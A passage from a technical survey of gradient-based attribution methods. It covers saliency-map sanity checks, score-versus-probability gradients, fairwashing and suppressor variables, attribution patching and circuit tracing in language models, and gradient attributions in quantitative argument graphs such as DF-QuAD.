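Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that integrated gradients fail the test only when it ignores the signs of the attributions, which agrees with the correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported. Yona and Greenfeld later found that some methods had failed because of the choice of task, not because they ignored the network's weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the backward pass unmodified responded to random weights.

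Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them developed LRP, which scores poorly on the test. Their first objection is that noise scores well. A common measure of the similarity between two maps includes their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returned random numbers without running the network would get an excellent score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient scores well.

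They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers have random weights. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should stay unimportant in the map. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, their theorem applies as follows. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%.

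Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the new class scores were strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the output had changed so little, a faithful map should not have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues then measured faithfulness differently, by blurring the 30 patches of an image with the highest attributions and recording how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done worse on the randomization test, but on the blurring test, over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether a map depends on the network at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

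They make a good case against such rankings, but it doesn't answer the evidence against guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found its maps unchanged even when every layer was random, which left no trained lower layers to preserve anything. Guided backpropagation's good result on the blurring test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Blurring the main object would probably lower the confidence of almost any good classifier, so a method that only outlines objects could do well without depending on the particular network.

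### Class scores and probabilities

Someone can also alter a saliency map without touching the image or the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to the scores z of all classes. The softmax then gives

e^(z_c + g) / Σ e^(z_i + g) = e^g e^(z_c) / (e^g Σ e^(z_i)) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_i),

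so every probability stays the same for every input. But every score gradient gains ∇g, which can draw almost any pattern into the map.

Baehrens and colleagues' 2010 definition avoids this problem because it differentiates the probability. Two classifiers with the same probability function therefore have the same explanation vectors.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, an image network. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted the top left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

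For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives how the two kinds of map are related. Before negative values are set to zero, the map for the probability of class c is

p_c Σ p_k (E_c − E_k),

where E_k is the map for the score of class k and the sum runs over all the other classes. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their score maps have the values 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at some position. The probability map for the first class then has the value 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.126. If someone adds 100 to all three score maps, the first one rises to 101, but the probability map still has the value 0.126. The subtraction also removes regions that support a competing class just as strongly.

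Lerma and Lucas point out that further training would not remove the added function, because the training error depends only on the probabilities. They think a network could even acquire such a function by accident.

Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why score gradients usually look sensible. A class score can be read as a measure of how typical an image is of its class, and they suspect that ordinary training makes this measure roughly right. To test this, they trained some networks to improve the measure and another to make it worse. They deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and checked how much accuracy was left. The networks with the improved measure had gradients that better identified unimportant pixels. Surprisingly, those gradients also identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than its own gradients did. But improving the measure lowered accuracy,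 from 78.0% to 72.2% in one version.

This suggests that a score gradient may show which pixels make an image look like its class, but not necessarily which ones the classifier uses to tell classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for explanation.

The practical evidence is less clear. Lerma and Lucas suggested that Grad-CAM may do better with scores, because the gradients of probabilities can vanish, and that integrated gradients may do better with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested networks with a planted trigger, so that the reason for a decision was known, and found the opposite for both kinds of method. For plain gradient methods, neither output was consistently better. Probabilities have the better theoretical case, but a user should check that saturation has not reduced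 the gradients to nearly zero.

The plain gradient also stays the same when a constant is added to every input and the network is adjusted to compensate. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients are the same, but gradient times input gives different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give different maps, because zero is black in one coding and white in the other. They give the same map if the baseline is a black image in both codings.

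### Changes that the data do not reveal

Changing a classifier is sure to preserve its probability gradient only if the probability stays the same for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows how a bank could exploit this. The bank's classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the weighted sum.

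This extra term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute weight has fallen from 90% to less than 0.1%, so the decision appears to be based on finances. Anders and colleagues differentiate the score, but differentiating the probability instead would not help, because with two classes its gradient gives the same shares.

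The gradient is still correct, because the classifier's output would change enormously if an applicant's income rose but their taxes did not. No such applicant exists, however, so this change doesn't show how the bank treats people.

Anders and colleagues consider data that vary in only d independent directions within a space of D features. They prove that, for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs as the first on all the data and whose gradient approximates the target. The mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most d/D if the entries of both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Photographs have far more pixels than ways in which they realistically vary, so d/D is small and the gradient can match the target closely.

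Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data can vary. In the bank's case, this turns (0.9, 400.1, −1000) into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and the discrimination is visible again. Applying the same remedy to the original classifier, with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives the same result. For photographs these directions are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate them.

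### Suppressor variables

A gradient can also mislead without any manipulation. Suppose a farmer weighs apples in crates. The scale shows a = z + b, where z is the weight of the apples and b is the known weight of the empty crate, which is unrelated to z. The model a − b predicts z exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so b has as much influence as a, but b alone carries no information about z. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

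Haufe and colleagues (2014) raised this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor that picks up only background noise can get a large weight because it helps remove noise from another sensor's signal. A researcher who reads the weights as a map of brain activity would then infer activity where there is none.

For linear models, one recommended correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose a model computes a − b to recover a signal z, where a = z + d and b = d, so its weights are 1 and −1. If z and d are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then a has a variance of 2, b has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The product is 2 − 1 = 1 for a and 1 − 1 = 0 for b, so the suppressor b gets a score of zero.

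Other attribution methods do not solve the problem. Suppose a crate has z = 2 and d = 3, so that a = 5 and b = 3, and that z and d both average zero because the farmer recorded differences from the usual weights. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give 5 to a and −3 to b, and so do Shapley values that fill in an unknown feature independently of the known one. Shapley values that fill in values likely given the known feature give 2.25 to a and −0.25 to b if z and d are normally distributed. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived such results for a two-feature classification problem and found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a non-zero score.

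The usual reply is that a gradient describes the model, not the data. Baehrens and colleagues had already written that their gradients explain a model that "may or may not capture the true situation". In the apple example, the model captures the situation perfectly, and it uses b. If the farmer enters a crate weight 1 kilogram too high, the result will be 1 kilogram too low, and a score of zero for b would hide this.

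Conversely, the covariance method can make a feature look important when the model ignores it. Suppose a model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal. Multiplying the weights (1, 0) by the covariance matrix gives both features the same score, whereas the gradient correctly gives x₂ a score of zero. The gradient is therefore better for finding errors in a model, while finding a disease's traces in the brain requires knowing how each feature relates to the disease.

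In their 2010 experiment on mutagenic molecules, Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain the model, but also suggested that chemists could have used them to discover toxic groups. A group could have a strongly negative gradient because it corrects for another feature in the model, even if it doesn't protect against mutations. The comparison with published chemistry makes this unlikely for the known groups, but there is no such check for a new one.

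### Do the maps help people?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that a method can satisfy mathematical axioms such as completeness and still not give a meaningful explanation. A more direct test of usefulness is whether people who see the maps can predict what a model will do, notice its faults or make better decisions.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), by Colin, Fel and colleagues, is the largest of the well-known studies. Its 1,150 participants studied a classifier's decisions, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its decisions on new images. The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it used details of leaves that most people don't know. They did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Maps may be most useful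 when it is enough to know which part of the image affected the decision. If a network confuses two similar objects, a map that highlights the object does not show what the network got wrong.

Finding a classifier's faults with attribution maps seems to be harder. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) showed 54 people the predictions and attribution maps of image classifiers and asked whether the classifiers were fit for use. They relied mainly on the predictions and largely failed to use the maps to recognise defective classifiers.

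In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas ran a randomized trial in which people guessed a person's age from a photograph. Seeing a model's guess made people more accurate, but adding a saliency map had no significant further effect on their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the map was random. Random maps therefore did little harm in this trial, but people also failed to notice that the maps were uninformative.

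## What can gradients explain in a language model?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. This makes it a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and a gradient can explain one of its predictions much as it explains an image network's. But a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a word such as "keys" can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers also take gradients with respect to the model's internal parts to find where in the network a prediction comes from.

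### One score per token

A model stores each token as a whole number and uses it to look up an embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. As *Typhoon* (2023) points out, this lookup has no derivative with respect to the token's number. The gradient therefore has to stop at the embedding, whose entries can vary continuously. Explaining one next-token prediction takes four steps:

1. Look up the embedding e of each token in the prompt.
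2. Run the model and choose the score q to explain, usually that of the token that came next.
3. Backpropagate from q to the embeddings, which gives each token a gradient g = ∂q/∂e.
4. Reduce each gradient to one number.

The fourth step is needed because the gradient has one entry per dimension of the embedding, while most users want one score per word, as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual ways to combine the entries into one score: the mean of the entries, the sum of their absolute values, the length of the gradient vector, and gradient times input, which is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

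Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", the explained score is that of "are", and embeddings have only two entries:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Mean | Sum of absolute values | Length | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| cabinet | (1, 2) | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.35 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

The sum of absolute values and the length lose the sign, so the two words look equally important. The mean and gradient times input keep a sign but give different results for "keys", because the positive and negative entries cancel differently. Gradient times input has the clearer meaning, because it estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding became all zeros, although no word has that embedding.

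All four reductions also discard the direction of the gradient, which we need to estimate the effect of a particular swap. If "key" has the embedding (1, 1.5), replacing "keys" with "key" changes the embedding by (−1, 0.5). The dot product of this change with the gradient is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, so the score of "are" should fall by about 0.5. The 0.2 in the table isn't enough to calculate this. Even with the full gradient, the estimate is rough because swapping one word for another is not a small step.

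We often want to know why a language model preferred one token to another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) therefore takes the gradient of a difference, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If "cabinet" has the gradient (−0.3, −0.4) for both verbs, its contrastive gradient is zero. The word makes both verbs less likely but doesn't influence the choice between them. Adding the same function to every score can distort an ordinary score gradient, but it doesn't change the contrastive gradient because the function cancels in the subtraction.

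### Attribution patching

The estimate for swapping "keys" and "key" also works for any vector inside the model. Most language models are transformers, which process a text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers a component produces for a given prompt are its activation.

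Activation patching directly measures a component's influence. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a prompt with the names swapped, and records the change in the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". This requires a separate run for each component, and a large model has tens of thousands of neurons in every layer.

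Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. If a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ its value on the contrasting prompt and M the output being measured, then

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all components at once. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) classes this method as the same technique as the input gradient of Baehrens et al., applied to a different part of the model.

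However, a patch is rarely a small step. Suppose the output depends on an activation as f(a) = a², and the patch moves a from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, from 1 to 4. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2. Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the path from 1 to 2, which is 3, and so give the correct change of 3 × 1 = 3.

The missing 1 is the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the square of the step (½ × 2 × 1² = 1). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that this term usually accounts for most of the error in real models. The term depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. It is almost unrelated to the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function (correlation 0.04), and a correction based on that curvature made the estimates worse.

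Their remedy computes the second-order term for the whole network, either once or at several points along the path. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks in the table are completing the sentence about Mary and John ("names") and recalling a fact ("facts"):

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
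|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The dashes mark models for which integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single second-order step overshoots. Taking smaller steps corrects this.

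In the results for facts on Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction both stopped at an error of about 41%, even though integrated gradients should be exact with enough points. The remaining error may come from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the intervention and the quantity that the gradients estimate.

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning sign for individual estimates, the ratio of the size of the second-order term to the size of the estimate. For f(a) = a², this ratio is 1/2 = 0.5. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. This is good enough to decide which components to correct or measure directly. In GPT-2, one attention head with a ratio of 1.32 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution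 patching.

### Relevance propagation for transformers

Another way to improve the estimate is to change the backward pass, as layer-wise relevance propagation does. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Transformers need special rules for the steps that are not simple weighted sums:

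- **Normalization** divides a vector by a measure of its size. The rule treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Activation functions** such as SiLU multiply their input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The rule treats the factor as a constant.
- **Attention** adds up information from earlier tokens using weights that depend on the text. The rule treats the weights as constants.
- **Gates** multiply two signals. The rule halves the gradient.

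The normalization rule fixes a failure of gradient times input. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged, so scaling the vector has no effect on the output. Gradient times input, summed over the vector's entries, measures the effect of a small change in scale, so the sum is zero however much the output depends on the vector. The normalization rule treats the divisor as a constant, which allows the sum to be nonzero.

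We can illustrate the gate rule with the function a², treated as a gate that multiplies a by itself. At a = 2 the output is 4, but gradient times input is 4 × 2 = 8. The rule halves the gradient, so the attribution becomes 2 × 2 = 4 and matches the output. For the patch from 1 to 2, however, the true change is 3, and the halved gradient gives an estimate of 1, which is worse than the ordinary gradient's estimate of 2. The rules make attributions add up relative to zero, but this does not guarantee a better estimate of a patch.

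The case for them is therefore experimental. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, without using the attention rule. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by that for relevance propagation:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
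| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance propagation did better in almost every case, with the same amount of computation. But correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true size. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model, neither method's estimates were close to the true values.

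*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the rules, including the one for attention, to find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Keeping the 200 or so highest-scoring neurons and setting the other MLP neurons to their average activations preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result and ten backward passes instead of one.

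They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed a group of neurons related to Texas, the model still named a capital, but of a different state. Suppressing the neurons tests what they do, so it gives better evidence than a high score alone.

### Attribution graphs

A score for each neuron doesn't show how the neurons work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, draw the steps behind one prediction as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and learned units inside the model, and its links show how much each node contributes to later ones. (Anthropic calls the units "features", although they are not inputs.)

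The units come from a second network, which Ameisen and colleagues train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes for whatever the second network fails to reproduce, and they fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt.

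After this, a unit's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is the earlier node's activation times a derivative, as in gradient times input. If one unit has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.5, another has 3 and −0.2, and an error node adds 0.1, the later unit's input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. The fixed model is linear between one unit and the next, so saturation and curvature cause no error.

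For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the units for a first number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

The sum is exact because the researchers held some quantities fixed, so the graph can't explain those quantities. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph links the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the head attended to it. If the head's weight on "Sally" is 0.9, the graph is computed with the weight fixed at 0.9, even if changing the last word to "Uncle" would lower it to 0.1. For multiple-choice questions, the graph also leaves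 out how the model recognised the right option. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". The attention rule in relevance propagation has the same limitation.

Some of the computation is also left in error nodes, whose causes the graph doesn't show. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. By default the graph also omits inactive units, though a model may answer a question because something switched off its "can't answer" units. The researchers also prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

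The second network may also work differently from the model it imitates. Across pairs of units, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier unit from the real model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after many. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for models with public weights, describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

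### Finding a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that look for circuits. They keep a method's highest-scoring connections, replace the activations everywhere else with those from a contrasting prompt, and compare the result with the full model. The score averages the gap over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best:

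| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

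Activation patching was too slow to run on Llama. On Qwen it did much worse than the gradient methods, although it measures the effect of each connection exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that the effects of cutting connections one at a time may not predict the effect of cutting many together, which is the same problem that redundant features cause for removal methods. But attribution patching also scores connections one at a time, so this can't fully explain why activation patching did worse.

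Accurately estimating the effects of single interventions is a different goal from finding a good circuit. GIM, a modified backward pass from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), is designed to find circuits. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single components, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

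### Larger models

The accuracy of the estimates seems to depend more on the task and the type of model than on the model's size. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the error on the names task was about the same for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-2, which is more than 60 times smaller. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation (0.089). Attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for a kind of change to the input whose true effect was negative.

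A practical way to improve the estimates is to measure some effects directly and use them to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. If the estimates for a sample of neurons are typically 0.1 too low, adding 0.1 to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons should make most of them more accurate. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

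Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned from earlier prompts can reduce them. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, such corrections reduced the error in the attention heads' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. The single-prompt correction also helped in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in any of these comparisons. Researchers have applied attribution graphs to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is now several generations old. Outside researchers can't compute gradients for closed models because that requires the weights.

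### Long outputs

Each of these methods explains a single next token, but a current model may write thousands of tokens before it gives an answer. One option is to explain every token separately and combine the scores, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does. The same paper warns that if a test keeps each input token with a probability equal to its score, a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and so can look more faithful than it is.

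Combining direct scores also misses influence that passes through text the model has written. Suppose a model reads a report, writes "the bridge is unsafe", and then recommends closing the bridge. The recommendation may depend mostly on that sentence and hardly at all directly on the report, even though the sentence came from the report. Backpropagation alone can't trace this influence, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative.

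*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by linking each piece of generated text to the earlier text that influenced it, then following the links back to the prompt. (Anthropic's attribution graphs instead link units inside the model.) If 0.9 of the recommendation's score comes from the sentence about the bridge, and 0.8 of that sentence's score comes from the report, the report's indirect share is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The paper tests the method by deleting sentences from the prompt and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, adding the graph improved the results in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. *FlashTrace*, which *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reviews, similarly traces scores back through the generated tokens.

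Models that work as agents produce even longer chains, because they call tools and act on the results many steps later. *Tokengeist* (2026) provides a test set of 685 conversations with marked sources for 3,970 passages, including chains that run through several turns. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for agents, finds that the cause of an action often lies far back in the record and affects the action through several intermediate steps. A gradient taken at the final action can give the original cause a score near zero if each later step has restated the information the agent needed from that cause.

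## How can a gradient explain the strength of an argument?

Gradients are hard to interpret for text because a word can't change slightly. An argument graph, which lays out the arguments for and against a claim, avoids this problem because each argument has a number that can change by any amount. A fixed rule computes the claim's strength from all the arguments, and the gradient measures how much each argument affects that strength.

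### Arguments, attacks and supports

An argument graph consists of arguments joined by one-way links. An attack links an argument to one it counts against, and a support links an argument to one it favours. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes the base score as the argument's intrinsic plausibility. Such a graph is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework.

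A gradual semantics is a rule that computes the strength of every argument from the base scores and the links. Older rules only sort arguments into categories such as accepted and rejected. Rapberger and colleagues give the example of a picnic that is a bad idea if the weather is bad and no friends are around. If nothing contradicts either assumption, the older rules reject the picnic, however unreliable the weather forecast is. A gradual semantics can give the picnic a higher strength when the forecast is unreliable.

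The main example here comes from Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. The same three researchers had argued a year earlier that the gradient is the most faithful score for a classifier's features. They took the graph from an earlier project on detecting rumours, which used deep learning to decide whether each reply in a thread attacks or supports the post it answers. Post A reports up to 20 hostages in a siege at a Sydney café, and seven replies follow:

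| Reply | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| B | Agrees with A | Supports A |
| C | Agrees and calls the news terrible | Supports A |
| D | Objects that all reports give the number as 13 | Attacks A |
| E | Calls B nonsense | Attacks B |
| F | Calls the number in D ridiculous | Attacks D |
| G | Finds F unconvincing | Attacks F |
| H | Insults the writer of F | Attacks F |

All eight posts have a base score of 0.5. A is the topic argument, the one whose strength is to be explained, and it counts as true news if its strength is above 0.5.

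### Computing the strengths with DF-QuAD

Yin and colleagues use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help people decide between options in complicated problems. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts it among the most popular gradual semantics.

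DF-QuAD computes the strength σ of an argument in two steps. The first step combines the strengths of all its attackers into one number, v_a, and those of all its supporters into another, v_s:

v_a = 1 − Π (1 − σ(X)), where the product runs over all attackers X,

v_s = 1 − Π (1 − σ(X)), where the product runs over all supporters X.

Without attackers, v_a is 0. One attacker of strength 0.5 gives v_a = 0.5, and two give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each further attacker of this strength adds less, and v_a never exceeds 1.

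The second step adjusts the base score τ:

σ = τ − τ · (v_a − v_s) if v_a ≥ v_s,

σ = τ + (1 − τ) · (v_s − v_a) if v_a < v_s.

If the attack is stronger than the support, the argument loses a share of its base score. If the support is stronger, the argument gains a share of the distance between its base score and 1. If the two are equal, its strength equals its base score.

The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the topic argument. For the rumour it goes as follows:

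1. C, E, G and H have no attackers or supporters, so each keeps a strength of 0.5.
2. G and H attack F with a combined strength of 0.75, so F has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.
3. F attacks D, which has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375.
4. E attacks B, which has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
5. B and C support A with a combined strength of 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and D attacks it with 0.4375. A therefore has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1875 = 0.59375.

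The system accepts the post as true. This order of calculation works only if no chain of links leads from an argument back to itself. In a graph with such cycles, the rule has to run repeatedly and may never reach a stable value, so Yin and colleagues exclude those graphs.

### The derivative of a strength

The links already allow an explanation in words: B and C support the post, and although D attacks it, F weakens D. But this does not show how much each reply matters. Yin and colleagues therefore define the attribution from an argument B to the topic argument A as a derivative:

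∇(B → A) = lim [σ_ε(A) − σ(A)] / ε as ε → 0,

where σ_ε(A) is the strength of A after the base score of B has changed by ε. A positive score means that a slightly higher base score for B would make A stronger. Each part of the definition has a counterpart in the method of Baehrens and colleagues:

| Explaining a classifier | Explaining an argument graph |
|---|---|
| Feature | Argument |
| Value of the feature | Base score of the argument |
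| Class probability | Strength of the topic argument |
| Trained model | Links and gradual semantics |
| Entry of the explanation vector | Argument attribution |

Yin and colleagues describe their scores as "in the spirit of gradient scoring", their name for the 2010 method, and cite the 2010 paper as an inspiration. Unlike features, all base scores share a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of units can't distort a comparison between arguments. The rules that produce the output are also public and short, whereas a classifier's may be unreadable.

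The derivative itself was not new to argumentation. Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022) had already proposed a gradient-based contribution function in a workshop paper on explaining why an argument's strength differs from its base score, and Yin and colleagues cite it next to their definition. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, later set out the function formally, alongside scores based on removal and Shapley values. They write the topic argument's strength as one formula in all the base scores and differentiate it. For example, if b attacks a and c supports b, the strength of a simplifies to

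σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) · (1 − τ(c)).

When all base scores are 0.5, the derivatives with respect to τ(b) and τ(c) are both −0.25. The main contribution of the 2023 paper is its analysis of what such attribution scores guarantee.

### Working backwards through the rumour

In a larger graph, the chain rule is easier to use than one long formula. It needs two kinds of derivative:

- An argument's strength changes by 1 − |v_a − v_s| per unit of its own base score.
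- It changes by τ per unit of v_s and −τ per unit of v_a if the attack is stronger, and by 1 − τ and −(1 − τ) if the support is stronger. An attacker changes v_a by the product of (1 − σ) over the other attackers, and a supporter changes v_s in the same way.

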